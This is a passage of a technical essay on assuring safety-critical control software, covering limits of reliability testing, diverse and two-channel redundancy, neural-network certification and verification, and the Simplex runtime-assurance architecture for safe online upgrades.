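Faster testing saves substantial time only when a program receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to an extremely high standard in a little over a year. Flight control programs process ten or more inputs a second, and each test has to include checking whether the answer is correct.

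Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, but point out that they then have to trust the simulator and the *oracle*, the procedure that judges each result. A billion simulated hours provide little evidence about a situation that the simulator gets wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it.

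A second shortcut is to extrapolate from debugging. Failures become rarer as programmers remove faults, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with one experimental program. Removing six faults cut its probability of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. The curve predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second. Finding the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

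Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, the chance of another 10,000 is 9%, and the chance of another billion is one in a million. An observer with good reasons for confidence before the test can claim more, but the test then adds little to that confidence. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

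A developer's record is one possible source of such confidence. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next system will also succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a billion. Combining the record with a long test helps, although Littlewood and Strigini expect no dramatic improvement.

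Complex software may fail no more than once in a billion hours even if nobody can demonstrate this in advance. The committees that wrote the guidelines for airborne software concluded that the available methods could not estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so they set no numerical requirement and prescribed good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounted to certifying by an insufficient method. In 2011 they reported that engineers still disagreed. Some wanted better practices without numbers, while others argued that the guidelines were right to omit a number nobody could demonstrate.

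These limits explain why developers could not rely on testing alone once complex software began to control more dangerous machines. But they had been published by 1993, long before Hobbs and colleagues described the rise of runtime assurance, so they cannot explain its timing by themselves.

### Why several versions of a program fail together

Engineers make reliable hardware from less reliable parts by using spares. If each of two power supplies fails once in 1,000 flights for unrelated reasons, both fail on the same flight once in a million flights. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers hoped to do the same with software by having separate teams write programs to the same specification, running all the programs, and using the majority output.

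Butler and Finelli show how assuming that programs fail independently can make a system's calculated failure rate very low. Suppose each of three programs gives a wrong answer once in a million executions, and the system fails when at least two are wrong on the same execution. If the errors are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, the system might never fail, or it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

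Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if failures were independent, and the assumption was rejected at the 99% confidence level. Programmers sometimes make the same mistake, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions would fail together even without shared mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but the actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or once in 10,000.

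Testing can miss this dependence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no double failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and the system hundreds of times more reliable than it was. So although experiments can refute independence for unreliable programs, they can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

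Using different versions of the software still helps. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had accumulated enormous experience with apparently no critical failure. But multiplying two versions' failure probabilities doesn't give the benefit of diversity in a particular system.

### What a simple second channel changes

Littlewood and Rushby identify a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor had two systems, either of which could shut it down. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was therefore required only to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired and much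 simpler, so engineers could hope that its design had no faults.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. For A, the relevant number is p_A, the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For B, it is p_B, the probability that the channel is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail dangerously. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. So a system failure requires A to fail on this demand and B to be imperfect.
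2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, which does not vary from demand to demand. For known values of p_A and p_B, it therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one failure in 10 million demands. Inputs that are hard for both A and B no longer invalidate the multiplication, because the second step assumes that an imperfect B fails on every input that makes A fail.

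Suppose 1,000 power stations have simple channels that came from the same development process. In 999 of them, the simple channel is perfect and the system never fails. In the other one, the system may fail every time channel A does, which is once in 10,000 demands. The average failure rate across all the stations is then one in 10 million demands, although no single station has that rate. The operator doesn't know which kind of station it has.

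The bound also reduces the amount of testing needed. Testing alone would require 30 million failure-free demands to show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in 10 million demands. Showing a rate of at most one in 10,000 for channel A requires only 30,000, and Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible down to about that level. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from analysis of the simple channel, such as a mechanically checked proof.

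Much therefore depends on whether 1 in 1,000 is a believable figure for B. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A proof that the code matches its specification is not enough, because the specification may be wrong.

The channels must also share as little as possible. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes that make both fail at once, such as a misunderstood requirement or a faulty common sensor, so the bound becomes roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest a cautious value of 1 in 100,000 for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend. The bound in the example is then 1.01 failures in 100,000 demands. Almost all of that comes from C, so improving either channel would reduce the risk very little.

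Assessors also don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and an unexpected result in one channel may reduce their confidence in the other. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a different method for handling this uncertainty, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the chance of B being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

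Most safety filters monitor a controller that runs continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby's version for monitors fits them better. It replaces p_A with the rate at which the complex channel would break a safety rule. In a Simplex system, "channel B" has to include the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, since a fault in any of them could prevent a safe takeover. If the chance of a fault in any of these parts is 1 in 1,000, meeting a target of one accident in a billion hours requires a primary controller that would cause one in a million hours without the filter. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 million failure-free hours, or about four months for 1,000 machines running continuously. Without the filter, the same machines would need 342 years to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion target.

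A perfect filter is guaranteed to protect the machine from any primary controller, even a random one, but there is a probability p_B that the filter is imperfect. If the controller needs the filter to intervene every hour, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the filter is faulty leaves an average risk of up to one accident in 1,000 hours. This calculation supports the advice of Hobbs and colleagues to keep some confidence in the primary controller. It also means that a developer should count every necessary intervention as a failure of that controller.

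### The cost of false activations

A second channel can also act when it should not. At a nuclear power station, either channel can shut down the reactor unnecessarily, which is usually expensive rather than dangerous. But a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause the kind of crash its filter is supposed to prevent.

Littlewood and Rushby account for false alarms by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it does. Suppose a primary controller would cause an accident once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the failure reduces this to once in 10 million hours. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is prone to false alarms, in which case it raises one every 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then one false alarm in a million hours. If a false alarm does a hundredth of the harm of an accident, false alarms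 add only a tenth to the remaining risk. If it does as much harm, they add ten times the risk of the accidents the monitor misses. The total is still about a ninetieth of the original risk, but further effort should go into preventing false alarms.

A monitor can follow its specification and still cause harm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor checking the data on one of the aircraft's electronic links treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of a fault. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the displays. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there, because implausible data were a poor indication of a broken link and a false alarm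 could do serious harm.

Efforts to avoid false alarms can disable a monitor when it is needed. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning system suppressed its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms, since a working fuel computer could judge the levels more accurately. They would instead have monitored how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and seemed unlikely to cause false alarms.

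## Why complex and learned controllers resist proof and certification

Testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, so developers of dangerous machines need other evidence that a controller is safe. They can show that they built it in a disciplined way, or prove mathematically what it will do. Both approaches work for conventional controllers of moderate size, but they are hard to apply to a controller that gets its behaviour from training.

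### How engineers check conventional airborne software

DO-178C, the current edition of the guidelines for airborne software, sorts software into five levels by the consequences of a failure, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). The more serious the consequences, the more objectives the developer has to meet.

Many of these objectives concern how requirements become code. Developers break a general requirement into detailed *low-level requirements*, then write code to fulfil them. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), developers must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. A line without a requirement might do something nobody asked for.

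Developers also derive their tests from the requirements. They then measure *structural coverage*, the extent to which these tests exercise the program's structure. Suppose a car brakes if an obstacle is too close and the car is moving forwards, or if someone presses an emergency button. Statement coverage only requires the tests to run every statement. Decision coverage requires the whole rule to come out both true and false. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

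| Test | Too close | Moving forwards | Button pressed | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the distance, tests 1 and 3 only in the movement, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. If some code never runs during the tests, either that code does something unintended or a requirement or test is missing.

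### Full coverage of a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the results. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A program for this needs only a short loop, but its behaviour depends on the weights, which a training algorithm adjusts automatically.

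One test is therefore often enough for full coverage. The loop runs for every unit, and among hundreds of units some sums will be positive and others negative, so a single test exercises both outcomes of the program's only real decision. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input covered all of the code. If a developer replaced every weight with a random number, the code would stay the same and coverage would probably still be complete, but the controller would be useless.

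Tracing fails for a similar reason. An engineer can trace the loop to the requirement to run a network, but cannot point to the weights that make an aircraft turn right when another approaches from the left. DO-178C has a category for data that changes a program's behaviour, such as configuration tables. A developer who classified the weights this way would have to verify all behaviour that results from them, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

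*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the link between requirements and implementation in machine-learning systems "statistical rather than deterministic". After training, a typical control network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but training only makes the desired behaviour likely for inputs that resemble the training data. EASA has therefore recommended checking the data, the learning process and the finished model separately.

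These problems do not rule out certification at the lower levels. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as the low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the gaps in tracing and coverage do not matter there. They conclude that a network can meet all the remaining objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts the same for a system at Level C, where objectives for low-level requirements apply. It reports that no relevant coverage metric exists for its networks and relies partly on a test data set to cover the requirements. Neither analysis extends to a controller whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

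### Controllers that change in flight

Dmitriev and colleagues leave out systems that keep learning during operation, because they add "another layer of substantial complexity". *Adaptive controllers* raised this difficulty before modern neural networks did. They change their own settings while they work, for example to keep an aircraft flying after wing damage.

A small example shows what this does to a proof. Suppose an error x grows at an unknown rate a unless the controller counteracts it:

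dx/dt = ax + u, with the command u = −kx.

If k is fixed, the error dies away whenever k is greater than a, so an engineer who knows the largest possible a only has to check that k exceeds it. An adaptive controller can work without this value by raising k for as long as an error remains, for instance according to dk/dt = x². Then k depends on the whole history of the error during the flight. Because x² is never negative, k can only rise, and small measurement errors will keep pushing it up. Real actuators respond with a delay, so a very high k eventually makes the aircraft oscillate. The designer can cap k, but then has to show that the cap is high enough for every kind of damage the controller must handle.

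Testing has a related weakness here, since the controller in service may no longer have the settings that the engineers tested.

There is direct evidence that this problem led engineers to runtime assurance. In *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, an undated talk abstract, Schierman writes that more than a decade of advances in adaptive control were still not widely used in unmanned aircraft, because engineers lacked the analysis tools that certification requires. He presents runtime assurance as an additional layer of protection and describes progress in a US Air Force initiative on it that began in 2004. Schierman led such work at Barron Associates, which develops advanced control systems, so he had an interest in the method but also knew first-hand why the work was done. The initiative's 2004 start shows that complex controllers were already creating demand for runtime assurance before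 neural networks became common in machines.

### Why proofs about controllers grow so quickly

A mathematical proof could in principle replace both tracing and coverage, because it would apply to every input, not just the tested ones. The obstacle is the number of situations it must cover. If engineers divide each variable into 100 values, a car described by its position and speed has 10,000 possible states. A system with eight variables has 10¹⁶ states, and a computer checking a million a second would need more than 300 years to check them all.

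The proof must also cover how the machine's state changes over time. Even if engineers know every command a controller can issue from a given set of states, they must still work out which states those commands lead to, then repeat the analysis from there. They usually cannot calculate the resulting set exactly, so they enclose it in a simpler shape, and the error can build up at each step.

A program that checks a controller for safety may report a possible collision where none can happen, because it overestimates the states the system can reach. Suppose the state is a point on a plane that turns by 45° around the centre at every step, and the possible states form a square. The real square keeps its size as it turns. But if the program can store only upright squares, at each step it has to turn its last square and draw a new one around it, √2 times as wide. After eight steps the real square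 is back where it began, but the computed one is 16 times as wide. After 20 steps, or two seconds at ten steps a second, it is 1,024 times as wide. Shapes that can turn with the states avoid this error but take more computation, and a neural network in the loop adds other errors.

ReLU units also make verification harder. Consider a network with one input x and two units whose outputs are added. The first unit outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. Suppose a program must prove that the sum never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove this. The program can prove it by considering positive and negative x separately, because one unit is zero in each case.

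Once it is fixed which units are active and which are inactive, a ReLU network is linear, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly. But a network with n units may have up to 2ⁿ such cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means nobody knows a method that solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Verification is this hard partly because a network can encode a logic puzzle, so a program that always verified networks quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

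The result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, makes use of this. It first solves only the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU rule, then repairs the units that break the rule. It considers a unit's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues often found that once they had split about 10% of the units, the limits on the rest followed automatically. In a network of 300 units, splitting 30 gives at most about a billion cases, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ for splitting them all.

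### Collision-avoidance networks in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware. The developers replaced the table with 45 networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units and took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) and the intruder's speed. The output was "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

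Earlier programs written specially to verify neural networks had handled only very small ones, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Earlier work on ReLU networks had relied on major simplifying assumptions. Some of Reluplex's results were:

| Property | Result | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
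| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| With a near intruder approaching from the left, it advises a strong right turn | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, it never advises a strong turn | timed out for 1 network | – |
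| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", it advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | false for 1 network | 11 hours |

The second property failed because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder was far away. This turned out to be acceptable behaviour, so the mistake was in the property, and a proof is only as useful as the property it checks. Katz and colleagues also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and acknowledge that rounding errors kept them from fully guaranteeing their results.

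These properties describe the advice given in a single situation, so proving them does not prove that two aircraft will avoid a collision. That proof would also have to include how both aircraft move after each piece of advice.

### What verification programs can prove in 2026

Verification has improved greatly since then. Verification programs now compete each year on standard problems and hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 programs and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks,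 but now allows only 116 seconds for each property.

The leading programs calculate limits on each unit's output, much like the quick estimate in the two-unit example, and split the problem when these limits are too loose. Graphics processors let them treat many cases at once. The table shows the range of networks in the competition:

| Network | Weights and similar parameters | Inputs | Property | Time per problem |
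|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | drone settles into stable flight | about 30 s |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | machine stays inside a safe set | about 90 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | correct advice in a given region | 116 s |
| Small image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | same label after tiny changes to the image | 100 s |
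| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | same label after changes to one or more pixels | 20 min on average |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is large, but if only one pixel may change, most of its units stay either active or inactive throughout, which leaves few cases to check separately. The safety certificates are tiny, but the proof has to cover every state the machine could be in. The certificate problems also come closest to verifying a controller together with its machine, and they involve no more than six variables.

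The networks that drive cars or control general-purpose robots are much larger. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, build on language models and commonly have billions of parameters. One with 3 billion would be about 20 times the size of VGG-16 and 230,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification possible. End-to-end driving models turn camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands. A single high-definition colour image has about 6.2 million values, while the largest input in the competition has 1.2 million.

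Even a much faster program would not make the property easier to state. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is a rule about the street, but the network's inputs are pixels, and nobody has a formula for all the images that show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore often prove that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer, but such a proof gives little information about how the network behaves on a different street. One set of problems in the competition takes another approach, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. It adds a second network in front of the first to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. This reduces the inputs to four, but the proof then applies only to images that the second network can generate.

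Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks then perform worse. Of six image classifiers trained this way, the best one on small photographs labelled 85% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% of the test images that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. It ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on another 14%. The classifiers trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled only about 57% of the images correctly, even before any change.

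The verification programs also contain faults. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed program and one for the winner. The second-placed program had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The organizers eventually want to require each program to output a proof that others can check.

Some small learned controllers may therefore no longer need a filter to make up for being impossible to verify, and their number should grow. The complexity argument of Hobbs and colleagues remains strong in 2026 for controllers that steer by camera. The 94% solved figure is weak evidence about these controllers, because researchers designed the competition's problems to be within or near the reach of current programs.

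### Why the filter's proof stays the same size

Hobbs and colleagues claim that a more complex primary controller does not make the filter harder to verify. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues define the switching rule for every possible pair of machine state and proposed command, so the rule depends on the network only through its command. For the car approaching a wall, the state is a distance and a speed, and the command is one acceleration. The proof therefore involves three numbers, whether the network has 13,000 parameters or 3 billion. It avoids the 2ⁿ cases by covering every possible command, including those the network would never issue.

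The rest of the proof can still grow. The predicted next state and the safe set both depend on the machine, and the safe set also depends on the safety rules:

| Change | Proof about the controller and machine together | Proof about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The network gains more units | harder, exponentially in the worst case | unchanged |
| The controller pursues a more complicated goal | often harder | unchanged |
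| The machine gains more moving parts | harder | harder |
| The designers add a safety rule | harder | harder |

In an example by Hobbs and colleagues, describing two aircraft flying in formation at the same height takes eight variables, four positions and four speeds. A robot with 20 joints needs 40, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting any object it picks up. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for finding safe sets do not generally scale to such systems and may find a set much smaller than the largest possible one. A set that is too small causes nuisance interventions. Simulating the backup manoeuvre during operation avoids calculating the whole set, but shifts some of the work to the onboard computer.

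Safety rules can also conflict. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from a wall, with a truck 5 m behind it at the same speed. The car can brake at 5 m/s² and the truck at 4 m/s². The car can avoid the wall by braking fully, which stops it in exactly 40 m, or avoid being hit by the truck by keeping its speed, but it cannot do both. The truck needs 50 m to stop and has at most 45 m if the car stops before the wall. Designers therefore cannot verify each rule separately and combine the results. With ten rules there are 45 pairs that might conflict, and three or more rules may conflict even when every pair is compatible.

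Hobbs and colleagues are therefore right, but their claim covers only one source of difficulty. A filter saves the most work when the controller is much more complicated than the machine, as with a large network steering a car that can always stop. It saves less on a walking robot, which may fall over if it stops mid-step. If the filter needs another neural network to measure the distance to the wall, the engineers also have to justify trusting that network.

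A filter can also keep a network from improving. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. In one version of the training, the backup controller replaced each dangerous command and the network learned only from the replacement. When the researchers tested these networks from 1,000 starting positions, every run ended with a dangerous command, after an average of about 15 of the 500 steps. Other networks received a penalty for each dangerous command during training and issued none in the same 1,000 tests. The experiment covered only one simple machine, but it shows why engineers should examine the primary controller's original commands as well as those the filter lets through.

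### When a simpler controller is the better choice

The advice of Hobbs and colleagues to do without runtime assurance where engineers can verify the controller itself, or where a simple one would do, is easiest to understand from an example. Suppose a motor pulls a machine towards a target. Let x₁ be its distance from the target and x₂ its speed, and let the controller command an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂. The safety rule is that neither x₁ nor x₂ may go beyond 1 in either direction. Hobbs and colleagues use the function

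V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

As the machine moves, V changes at a rate of −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive, so V never increases. Every state with V below 1 obeys the rule, so a machine that starts in one of them will always obey it, provided the motor can deliver the commanded acceleration. This proof takes a few lines. A filter would only add parts that could fail, because the engineers have already proved what it would guarantee.

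The simple controller may be slower or use more energy than a learned one, and the developer has to decide whether the difference justifies adding a filter. In many machines it does not. For example, a pump that keeps a tank at a constant level gains little from a neural network.

Sometimes a controller's complexity comes from hardware limits rather than the task. The developers of ACAS Xu turned to neural networks mainly because the networks needed less memory than the 2-gigabyte table, although they sometimes also gave better advice. If the aircraft's certified hardware could hold the table, engineers could keep it and avoid verifying ReLU units, but they would still have to show that the table's advice was safe.

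## Changing the software without repeating the verification

Engineers verify a particular version of a program. When developers change it, some of the old evidence may no longer apply, and somebody has to work out what to test or prove again. Hobbs and colleagues give the wish to avoid this work as the third reason runtime assurance became popular. They argue that developers can change the primary controller without repeating the verification, because the filter's proof does not depend on that controller.

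Lui Sha and others at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense, developed the Simplex architecture in the early 1990s. Its original purpose was to let operators upgrade control and radar systems while those systems were running.

### What a change costs without a filter

A developer who changes ten lines of a flight controller must first do an *impact analysis* to find out what else the change could affect, such as functions that use the same variables or tasks that share the processor. The developer then runs *regression tests* to check that everything that worked before still works. If an authority has approved the system, the developer must also persuade it to extend the approval to the new version.

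A small change can still require a lot of analysis. In a thesis on updating safety-critical systems without stopping them, Mugarza Inchausti notes that even an update to a component with no safety function must not harm the safety or timing of the whole system. For example, a program that only records data can delay the brakes if it takes too much time on a shared processor. Updates also commonly require shutting down and restarting the system, which some operators cannot accept. But keeping the old software leaves the system open to attacks that an update would have prevented.

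*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes two cases from industry. In the first, a research department found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality, and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The improvement needed only simple changes to the control logic and some new settings. But the technician who had written the plant's several hundred lines of control code had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars in downtime. The line manager persuaded management not to install the improvement.

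The second story is about a factory with controllers from five vendors. When an old machine failed, the best replacement came from yet another vendor. Nobody could predict how the new machine would affect the timing of the rest, so engineers had to test it extensively while the factory stood idle. Integration cost several times as much as the machine itself and took several times longer than planned.

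Both are anecdotes about unnamed factories, so they illustrate the problem without measuring it. The first also shows why the problem is hard to measure, since the main loss was an improvement that the plant never made, which does not appear on any invoice.

Operators also could not always choose when to upgrade. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1996) point out in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* that commercial components keep systems affordable but make the buyer dependent on the vendor's upgrades, some of which will inevitably contain bugs.

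### Why majority voting gets in the way

Operators who needed high reliability usually ran copies of the same program on several computers and used the majority's output. Sha and his colleagues noticed that this makes improvement almost impossible, and called the problem the *upgrade paradox*. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the two old ones outvote it whenever its output differs, however good the new program is. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the majority is wrong and the system fails.

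Sha and colleagues' solution was to stop comparing outputs. Two controllers can issue different commands and both be acceptable, as long as each keeps the machine within the same requirements. They call such controllers *analytically redundant*. Their everyday example is an airliner's oxygen masks, which can replace the pressurized cabin air to keep passengers alive, although nobody would prefer them.

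In the three-computer version of Simplex, one computer, the leader, controls the machine while the other two check whether the machine stays within the requirements. If a majority of the checking computers detect a violation, one of them takes over as leader. This takes at most twice the longest sampling period in the group, counted from when the violation becomes detectable. If the slowest computer takes a measurement every 50 ms, the new leader is in control within 100 ms. A single upgraded computer can therefore lead and improve the control, and the other two can replace it if it fails.

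### An online upgrade, step by step

The group demonstrated Simplex on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*). An electrical discharge breaks up gases so that they form a thin film on a wafer. The group also derived the logic that chooses a controller in every sampling period, based on how the physical system's state is changing (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*).

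A simpler process is enough to show how an upgrade works. Suppose a chamber must never get hotter than 400 °C. The old controller is a thermostat that switches the heater off above 350 °C. Engineers have written a new controller that should hold the temperature more precisely, and they want to install it without stopping production. Sha and colleagues divide the replacement into stages:

1. The system starts the new controller next to the old one, which stays in charge.
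2. The new controller receives the temperature measurements and calculates commands. The system monitors these commands but does not send them to the heater.
3. The system waits until the new controller's output settles. Many controllers base their commands partly on past errors, and a new one starts without any history. If it took over at once, it might cut the heat sharply and spoil the batch. The old controller can also hand over its stored values.
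4. The system disconnects the old controller's output and connects the new one's.

If several controllers have to change together, the system waits until all of them have settled and then switches them at the same moment. If one switch fails, the system can return to the old controllers automatically.

The second stage catches crude mistakes, such as a controller that commands full heat at 390 °C because of a unit error. It cannot catch everything, because the unused commands don't affect the temperature. A controller that tends to overheat the chamber may look reasonable while the thermostat holds the temperature steady. Engineers therefore keep the thermostat as a backup after the switch and use a filter to supervise the new controller.

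The heater stays hot for a while after the power goes off, so the temperature keeps rising. Suppose the rate of rise r dies away gradually, and the total further rise equals 5 seconds at the rate when the power went off. The chamber is then in the safe set if its temperature T satisfies

T + 5r ≤ 400.

Suppose a bug makes the new controller heat at full power, which raises the temperature by 3 °C a second. The filter checks once a second. At 380 °C, it predicts 383 °C at the next check. If the thermostat took over then, the temperature would peak at 383 + 15 = 398 °C, so the filter allows the command. At 383 °C, the same calculation gives a peak of 401 °C, so the filter immediately gives control to the thermostat. The chamber peaks at 398 °C and production continues, although less precisely than the engineers had hoped. They read the recorded data, correct the bug, load the new version and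 go through the same stages again.

Kloos and Majumdar, in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, describe the same arrangement and note that returning to the old controller may worsen performance.

In one demonstration by the SEI group, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members changed the control software and inserted any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the control could get better but not worse. In the three-computer version, even someone with full administrator rights on one computer could not degrade the control. Sha's later group at the University of Illinois put a similar pendulum online in a laboratory called Telelab. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes how people could submit control software to Telelab over the web and watch on video how it performed. If the software had a bug, Telelab detected that control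 was getting worse and took over before the pendulum fell.

### Sha's argument for a simple backup

Foo's slides summarise a 2001 article of the same title, in which Sha turned this experience into a general argument. It starts from three assumptions. More complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every project has a limited budget. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, gives a formula that fits these assumptions:

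R = e^(−kCt/E).

R is the probability that the program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Halving the effort has the same effect on reliability as doubling the complexity.

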